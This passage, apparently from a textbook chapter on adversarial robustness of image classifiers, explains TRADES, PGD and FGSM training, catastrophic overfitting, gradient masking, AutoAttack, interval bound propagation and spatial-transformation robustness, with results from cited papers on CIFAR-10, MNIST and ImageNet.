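Training on a mixture of ordinary and worst-case losses weakens the guarantee. An average worst-case loss of 0.069 guarantees roughly 90% robust accuracy. If 0.069 is instead the mean of the ordinary and worst-case losses, the worst-case loss could be as high as 0.138, which guarantees only about 80%. But when the network cannot fit all its worst cases, part of the training still goes toward ordinary accuracy.

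Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this balance adjustable with a method called TRADES. They split robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs the network gets wrong, and boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker could make it get wrong. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 pictures and an attacker can fool it on another 35, its natural error is 10% and its boundary error is 35%.

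The TRADES loss has a term for each kind of error. Without the additions for unlabelled data in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one input is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x') \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when two such lists are identical and positive when they differ. A larger β puts more weight on robustness. The inner search takes a few PGD steps towards the perturbation that changes the output most, regardless of the label.

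Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 10% on every input in a perturbation set. Standard adversarial training then has a worst-case loss of 2.3. In TRADES, if the probabilities of the other labels are also the same across the set, the second term is zero and only the ordinary loss trains the network to predict the correct label. Since the second term needs no label, it can also use unlabelled images.

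TRADES is one of many methods that use a consistency loss, which penalizes a model for giving different outputs on an input and its altered copy. Some compare final probabilities, and others compare values from inside the network. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* argues that worst-case augmentation alone doesn't explicitly require the outputs to match. It proves an upper bound on worst-case error that is the sum of the ordinary training error, the total ℓ1 distance between the outputs and their worst-case counterparts, and a term for the model class and the amount of data. The proof assumes, among other things, that no transformation changes the label. For practical use, the paper recommends the squared ℓ2 distance between logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, because the ℓ1 distance isn't differentiable everywhere.

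The loss also determines which perturbation the inner search selects. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) criticises the usual zero-sum form, in which the search maximises the same loss that training minimises. With three or more classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss need not cause an error. Suppose that on perturbation A the network gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two wrong classes 30% each, and that on perturbation B it gives the correct class 45% and the wrong ones 50% and 5%. The loss is 0.92 on A and 0.80 on B, so the search selects A, although only B is misclassified. The paper proposes a search that maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while training still minimises the usual loss.

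### One worst case for each input, or one for all

When the perturbation set comes from a list A of transformations, such as rotations, the search can choose a separate transformation for each input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A} L(\theta, a(x_i), y_i)$$

or a single transformation for the whole dataset:

$$\max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a(x_i), y_i)$$

Suppose rotating a cat picture left gives a loss of 3.0 and rotating it right gives 0.1, while the losses are reversed for a dog picture. The worst-case loss averages 3.0 if the rotation is chosen separately for each picture, but 1.55 if both pictures must be rotated the same way, because either direction then gives a high loss on only one of them.

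The shared objective can never exceed the per-input one, and the two are equal only if a single transformation is the worst for every input. The gap in error rate can be close to 100 percentage points. If each of 100 pictures is misclassified under only one of 100 rotations, and that rotation is different for each picture, no single rotation causes more than 1% errors, yet robust accuracy is zero. A shared worst case is a sensible model of a crookedly mounted camera, but not of an attacker who can choose a different transformation for each picture.

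The position of the maximum isn't enough to tell the two objectives apart. Liang and colleagues also write standard adversarial training with the maximum outside the sum, but they take it over a separate perturbed version of every input, so the value is the same as with the maximum inside the sum.

### Points or distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average cost of moving the data from one distribution to the other. If the cost is the distance moved, an average budget of 0.5 over two inputs lets an attacker move one of them by 1.0 and leave the other unchanged. The attacker can then reach an error 0.8 away from an input, which would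 be out of reach in a norm ball of radius 0.5.

Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a price γ for movement. For each input, the search then looks for

$$\max_{x'} \big[ L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x) \big]$$

where c is the cost. With squared distance as the cost, a smooth loss and a high enough price, the expression in brackets has a single peak that gradient ascent can reach. This settles the doubt about the inner search and allows Sinha and colleagues to certify robustness. The drawback is that a high price keeps the perturbations small, and they describe the robustness they can prove as "moderate".

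*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) searches for a probability distribution over perturbations of each input. A distribution's average loss can't exceed the highest loss from any allowed perturbation, so a search that only maximized average loss could do no better than put all the probability on the worst one. The method therefore also rewards variety, which exposes the network to many damaging perturbations. Danskin's theorem needs extra assumptions here, because the space of distributions may not be compact.

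A distribution can also stand for a whole source of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats robustness to perturbations separately from domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several distributions and must work on one it has never seen. Its applications include medical imaging, where a network that works well on average in a new hospital may still fail on small perturbations of individual images.

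### MaxUp and AugMax

*MaxUp*, by Gong, Ren and colleagues, draws several randomly augmented copies of each training input and trains on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-k search is repeated at every training step and can use any random augmentation. On ImageNet, with four CutMix copies per image, it raised the ordinary accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 network from 78.6% to 78.9%. A smaller network gained more on CIFAR-100, where ordinary accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.3% with four copies, but only to 74.4% with 20. These experiments measured generalisation and did not include attacks on the classifiers.

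Gong and colleagues show that, for small Gaussian noise, taking the maximum loss over several noisy copies adds a penalty proportional to the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. With four copies and noise of standard deviation σ, the penalty is about 1.03σ times that length. If the loss is roughly linear, an attacker who moves a 3,072-value picture as far as the noise typically does can raise the loss by about 55σ times that length. The worst of four noisy copies therefore raises the loss by about 2% as much as the attacker can.

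MaxUp improved adversarial robustness when combined with randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 43% with ordinary Gaussian augmentation and 57% with either MaxUp or PGD-based training. At a radius of 1.0, it was 23% with Gaussian augmentation, 40% with MaxUp and 38% with PGD-based training. Gong and colleagues tried between 5 and 150 copies per image in these experiments.

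*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) makes only part of the augmentation adversarial. It builds on AugMix, which applies several random chains of operations to a picture, blends the results in random proportions and mixes the blend with the original. AugMax keeps the operations random but uses gradient ascent to find the proportions with the highest loss. It trains on original and altered pictures with equal weight and adds a consistency loss.

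Wang and colleagues mainly tested AugMax on images with 15 kinds of common corruption, such as blur, noise and snow. For one CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy on corrupted images was 71.7% after ordinary training, 89.1% with AugMix and 92.1% with AugMax. On ImageNet the gain over AugMix was only 0.4 points, and accuracy on uncorrupted images fell by the same amount. Part of the improvement came from a new normalisation layer. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the full method beat plain AugMix by 1.7 points, and adding the layer to AugMix accounted for 0.7 of them.

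Another comparison, on CIFAR-100, varied how much of the augmentation was adversarial. AdvMax, a variant made for this test, uses adversarial operation settings as well as adversarial proportions.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| PGD | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AdvMax | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| AugMax | 78.5% | 64.0% |

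PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points and did not improve performance on corrupted images. On ImageNet, it took about seven times as long as AugMax per pass through the data. The comparison did not test norm-ball attacks, so neither result shows that PGD is a poor defence against them.

The only adversarial test of AugMax used the worst of ten random spatial transformations for each CIFAR-10 image. Accuracy was 63.2% with AugMax, 54.3% with AugMix and 30.3% with ordinary training. Ten random tries are a weak search for the worst case, and Wang and colleagues report no results under PGD.

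## Finding the worst case inside a norm ball

The guarantee behind standard adversarial training depends on how well its inner search finds the worst-case perturbation. Searching with one large step can leave a CIFAR-10 network with zero robust accuracy even though the training loss looks normal. Searching with many small steps works far better, and stronger attacks usually lower the measured robust accuracy of the resulting networks by only a few percentage points.

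### One step or many

The one-step search that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every input value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were exactly linear throughout the ball, no other point in it could give a higher loss, for the same reason as with the linear classifier.

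PGD makes no such assumption about the whole ball. In an ℓ∞ ball it works as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, bring it back to exactly ε. Bring any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it.
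5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π standing for the return to the set, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so FGSM training takes about twice as much as ordinary training, and seven-step PGD training takes about eight times as much.

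A small example shows how the extra rounds help. Suppose an attacker controls a single number δ between 0 and 1, and a change of δ raises the loss by 4δ(1 − δ), which peaks at 1 when δ = 0.5. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes a full step to δ = 1, where the rise is zero. PGD with a step size of 0.25 moves to 0.25, where the rise is 0.75, and then to 0.5, where the rise is 1 and it stops because the slope is zero. With a step size of 0.2, PGD would reach 0.4 and then alternate between 0.6 and 0.4, with a rise of 0.96 at each.

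An attacker who had to choose only one number, such as a rotation angle, could try a hundred values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, too many to search this way, and the model's loss may have many separate peaks as those values vary.

### A hundred thousand starting points

Mądry and colleagues tested whether it matters which peak PGD reaches. For each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The searches for each image ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with similar losses and no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

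They then trained on the inputs that PGD found, with a new random start each time an image came up. The MNIST search took 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 search took 7 steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 56.1% of test images under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The MNIST network's accuracy depended on how hard they searched:

| PGD steps | Random starts | Accuracy of the MNIST network |
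|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The differences are small, but they show that similar losses can lead to different outcomes, because a slightly higher peak can change the predicted class. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports a larger effect on a CIFAR-10 network. Running PGD for 100 steps from one start lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. When an outside tester used 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each, accuracy fell to 52.9%, though that test covered only 1,000 images.

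The experiment also does not rule out a much worse input that PGD almost never reaches, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If only one start in ten million led to such an input, 100,000 starts would miss it 99% of the time. All the starts used the same method on the same loss, so anything that keeps PGD from finding a worse input from one start could do so from all of them.

For very small networks, the worst case can be computed exactly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3 and used mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to calculate their robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1. For the PGD-trained network, the PGD attack gave a robust accuracy of 97.66% and the exact figure was 96.7%, so PGD had missed an adversarial example for about one digit in a hundred. The exact calculation was too slow at a radius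 of 0.3 and for networks trained on larger images.

### How one-step training collapses

The main purpose of Wong and colleagues' paper was to make adversarial training cheaper. Researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training, because the resulting networks resisted FGSM but not PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if the search started from a random point in the ball. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

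| Search used in training | Step size | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best FGSM run took 12 minutes and the PGD run 69 minutes. In the two runs that ended at 0.00%, the networks became fairly robust at first, then suddenly lost all robustness to PGD, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping before the collapse left the networks with 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD, but only about 71% ordinary accuracy.

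The one-number example shows how the collapse can happen without raising the training loss. Suppose that early in training a change of δ raises the loss by δ. FGSM steps to δ = 1, which is the true worst case, and training lowers the loss there. It can do this by flattening the line, which makes the network robust, or by bending the line into the curve 4δ(1 − δ), which removes the rise at δ = 1 but leaves a rise of 1 at δ = 1/2. FGSM finds no rise in either case, so the training loss is the same. PGD with small steps would find the peak.

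Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this bending in a real network. They computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each test image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. The average cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. Around the 23rd pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

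They found the same collapse in a network with one layer of just four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. Setting it to zero brought the average cosine back from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the ball, not only at its corners, where every value has moved by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so the variety of perturbations wasn't the explanation. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the total perturbation shorter, because the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping in both runs, plain FGSM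 with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35%, nearly the same as the 45.60% from FGSM with a random start.

A shorter step can't help much once the radius is large. Without early stopping, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with the same radius for training and attack:

| Training method | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
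| FGSM from a random point | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign addresses this collapse with a penalty that keeps the gradient at each image aligned with the gradient at a random point nearby. It makes FGSM training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time saved. The 9.92% for two-step PGD is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training did not collapse at radii up to 6/255, but FGSM training with a randomly initialized perturbation did collapse at 6/255.

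### Newer work on the collapse

A random start may only postpone the failure. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it delayed the failure from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. They instead started each search from perturbations saved earlier in training. *SORA* (2026) groups other remedies by whether they add noise, penalise suspicious behaviour or adapt the step size.

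Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. Both accounts could be true, since a network could forget shared features and learn to respond to a trigger instead. The backdoor account fits the jump in FGSM accuracy particularly well, because a network that recognises the FGSM perturbation could use it to recover the label.

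Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and a running average of recent ones. During the 100 batches of the collapse, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

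Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the one-step attack along the way. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Training therefore does little to push the weights back once they start to drift, just as lowering the loss at δ = 1 does not lower a peak at 0.5.

This suggested replacing the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this simple safeguard with a one-step method that uses a consistency loss. In four CIFAR-10 runs each way, two collapsed without the safeguard and none did with it. The guarded networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long. On CIFAR-100, the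 one-step method did slightly better, at 27.15% compared with 26.90%.

Four successful runs are weak evidence that collapse no longer occurs. Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and the safeguard was triggered in only one of them. Raising its threshold from 8 points to 10 left that run with 7.94% robust accuracy. The safeguard also fails for plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts too. Collapse remains a practical problem in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the source of the comparison figures, where one fast method averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs.

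### When the gradient hides the worst case

After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the network still had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD found adversarial examples for most images. This is gradient masking, in which damaging inputs still exist but following the gradient no longer leads to them. A masked network looks robust in any test that relies on the same gradient.

Some defences cause masking by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masking. Some of these cleaned up the picture before the network saw it, using an operation with no usable gradient. Since the cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the operation normally but ignored it when they computed the gradient.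 This and similar techniques reduced six of the seven defences to 9% accuracy or less when each was used alone. They found no sign of masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

They also listed warning signs that a test is flawed. One is that one-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones, as they did against the PGD-trained network in *The Power of Many*. Others are that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or that an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

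Masking can also come from the loss. Suppose a network's logits are 10 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class. Multiplying both by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability of the wrong class becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

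That set is AutoAttack, which has four parts. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps, and when progress stalls, they return to the best point so far and halve the step. In the one-number example, a search stuck between 0.4 and 0.6 would go back to 0.4, take a step of 0.1, and reach the peak. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

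The variety of attacks matters because each one can fail badly on some network. For one CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, the smallest-change attack found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with the same settings. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. It was much smaller for standard adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one trained with TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%.

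AutoAttack became the usual test because it needs no tuning, so researchers can't accidentally weaken it and their results are comparable. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It can reveal large errors in earlier tests even for methods that avoid collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 28.88% accuracy under PGD but 20.56% under AutoAttack for FGSM with GradAlign at a radius of 16/255.

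### Bounds from the other side

In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) write that searching for the worst-case perturbation can severely underestimate the worst-case loss, while methods that compute an upper bound can severely overestimate it. The upper-bound methods replace the perturbation set with a simpler set that contains it, then bound the loss over that larger set.

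The most common such method for norm balls is interval bound propagation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art training for certified robustness. It starts with the range of each input value and works out the range of every value inside the network, one layer at a time. If the ranges entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies by weights W and adds b, the ranges leaving it have

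$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit is simpler still, because applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. At the last layer, the calculation gives the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class, a quantity that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines as a difference between logits. If every lead is positive, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network.

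Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it ignores how values depend on one another. In the one-number example, δ and 1 − δ both range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic allows both to be 1 at once, so its upper bound on 4δ(1 − δ) is 4. The true maximum is 1, and FGSM found 0. Splitting the range of δ at 0.5 and bounding each half separately lowers the bound to 2, but a network with thousands of inputs has too many ranges to split them all.

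Certified training uses this upper bound in the loss instead of the value that a search finds. A low training loss then guarantees that the worst-case loss on the training images is also low, even if a search could not have found the worst cases. But training must also make the bounds tight, which restricts what the network can learn.

Training for certificates has little downside on MNIST. One network trained this way that Croce and Hein tested had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a radius of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. It was also the most robust MNIST network in their comparison, well ahead of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which had 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

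On CIFAR-10, which is harder, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified methods could not yet match adversarial training for large perturbations. There was also a gap at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where the best certificates come from randomized smoothing instead of interval bounds. Gong and colleagues certified 57% of test images at that radius, while five adversarially trained networks in Croce and Hein's comparison had accuracies of 66.1% to 72.9% under AutoAttack. These figures describe different networks, so the gap combines a real difference in robustness, robustness that nobody could prove, and adversarial examples that AutoAttack may have missed.

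## Rotations and translations, where the worst case can be found by listing

Nobody can try every picture in a norm ball, so a gap remains between the robust accuracy AutoAttack measures and the accuracy certificates guarantee. Rotations and shifts avoid most of this difficulty. They can change every pixel, but the attacker chooses only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. A researcher can list transformations at regular intervals, try them all and keep the worst. The researcher can then check how far a training search that uses little compute falls short of the worst case, and how much the shortfall matters.

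### A grid of 775 transformations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Black fills any space the picture leaves empty. Their grid has 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 transformations. A network gets credit for a picture only if it classifies all 775 versions correctly, including the original.

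An attacker could still use a transformation that lies between grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, which lowered the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks by between 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points. Grid accuracy therefore slightly overestimates robust accuracy. The error may be larger on ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart and Yang and colleagues did not test a finer grid.

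Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary training, random augmentation and worst-of-10. Worst-of-10 searches ten random transformations of each training picture for the worst one, the same kind of search that MaxUp uses.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on one random transformation | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
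| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Training on random pixel noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network almost no protection, but training on random rotations and shifts is very effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Worst-of-10 adds 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. It makes training about six times slower because each step needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each.

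On ImageNet, the network trained with random augmentation lost ten points of ordinary accuracy and, oddly, did better on randomly transformed photographs than on the originals. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain this, and whatever caused it may also account for part of the network's deficit relative to worst-of-10 training. But even among the photographs that each network classified correctly before any transformation, the randomly augmented network stayed correct across the whole grid for only 50%, compared with 69% for worst-of-10 and 41% for ordinary training.

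Lost image content doesn't explain the low accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, grid accuracy was still only 6.55%. The way the empty space was filled did matter, since networks trained with black fill did noticeably worse when tested with mirrored fill, and vice versa.

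Training on a wider range of transformations than the attacker may use can help. Engstrom and colleagues extended the training range to rotations of 40° and translations of about 13% of the picture, while leaving the attack unchanged. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose from 58.90% to 61.69% with random augmentation and from 69.17% to 71.15% with worst-of-10, probably because the attacker's most extreme transformations were no longer at the edge of the training range, where random draws seldom land. On ImageNet, random augmentation gained only one point and worst-of-10 fell from 52.76% to 50.23%.

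The network's predictions can also be put to a vote at test time, as in randomized smoothing, but using randomly transformed copies of the picture instead of noisy ones. This raised the grid accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with worst-of-10 on the larger set from 71.15% to 81.52%. With voting, the network trained on the 30° set reached only 77.33%. Voting adds up to 15° of rotation to the attacker's 30°, so the wider training range is especially useful with it. But voting lowered the grid accuracy of the ordinarily trained MNIST network from 26.02% to 18.80%.

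### What ten draws can find

If a share q of all transformations fools the network on some picture, k random draws include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

| Share of transformations that fool the network | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 1 in 775 | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Ten draws therefore reliably find failures that are common but hardly ever find rare ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that for most pictures only a few transformations in the grid fool the network, but for a significant minority at least 20% do.

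Random augmentation removed many of the common failures and left rarer ones, which ten draws often miss. When worst-of-10 was used as an attack on the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 20.13% and caused errors on about four fifths of the pictures that the grid could make the network misclassify. Against the randomly augmented network, it reduced accuracy only to 79.92%, about a third of the reduction the grid achieved.

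During training, however, the search is repeated each time the network sees a picture. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs went through the training pictures about 102 times, so worst-of-10 tried roughly 1,000 random transformations of each picture. If 5% of transformations fooled the network on a picture throughout training, then in about 41 of the 102 passes the search would find one that did. If only one in 775 fooled it, the search would have a 73% chance of finding that one at least once, and a single training step might not correct the error.

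### Random draws with a consistency penalty

Yang and colleagues tested whether a better loss could make up for a weaker search. They added a KL consistency penalty like the one in TRADES and compared results on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Training search | Penalty | CIFAR-10 grid accuracy | SVHN grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | No | 58.29% | 82.60% |
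| One random draw | Yes | 73.50% | 90.69% |
| Worst-of-10 | No | 71.17% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 | Yes | 77.47% | 92.71% |

On CIFAR-10, searching for a bad transformation adds 13 points without the penalty but only 4 with it. One random draw with the penalty does better than worst-of-10 without it and takes a fraction of the computation. In a closely related version of the method, increasing the search from 10 draws to 20 added only 0.2 points (from 77.34% to 77.52%) and took about three times as long.

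These figures are slightly biased in the penalty's favour, because Yang and colleagues chose its strength using grid accuracy on the test pictures. But they found that the penalty helped over a wide range of strengths, so this choice probably doesn't account for a 15-point gain. Training for robustness did not always lower ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, worst-of-10 training without the penalty raised it from 95.48% to 96.03%, which is consistent with a theorem that Yang and colleagues prove for such transformations.

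For rotations and shifts, then, most of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the worst case. This conclusion relies on these transformations having only three parameters. A few hundred random draws come fairly close to every possible transformation, so making the network's outputs agree at those points also constrains its outputs in between. The same number of draws leaves almost all of a 3,072-dimensional norm ball unexplored.

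Training on a single well-chosen transformation can also give most of the benefit of searching for the worst one. In their 2022 comparison of consistency penalties, Wang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on original pictures and copies rotated by exactly 60°, and another on the worst of five angles from 0° to 60°. They used a consistency penalty with both. Average accuracy over test rotations of up to 60° either way was 45.4% for an ordinary network, 66.5% with the fixed rotation and 71.1% with the search. These are averages over angles, so robust accuracy would be lower. Using a fixed 60° rotation assumes that the most extreme transformations differ most in their effect on the network. Engstrom and colleagues' plots give a reason for caution, since the angles at which a network misclassifies a given picture often form several separate ranges rather than one block at the extremes.

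### Gradient search as an attack and as a training method

PGD can search over the angle and the two shifts just as it searches over pixel values, but it is a weak attack here. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps against the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 62.69% accuracy. A single random transformation lowered accuracy slightly further, to 60.93%, and the grid search lowered it to 2.80%.

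PGD can get stuck because the loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many low peaks, and on MNIST it also has large flat areas where the gradient gives little guidance. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having only three parameters makes the problem worse, because PGD has no other direction in which to escape a low peak.

The weakness persists in recent work on a harder task. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a system for landing aircraft by camera. A network locates the corners of the runway, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They rotated 100 test images by up to 30° and counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure. AutoAttack's version of PGD found no more failures than random search, and fewer when the attacker could also change the contrast.

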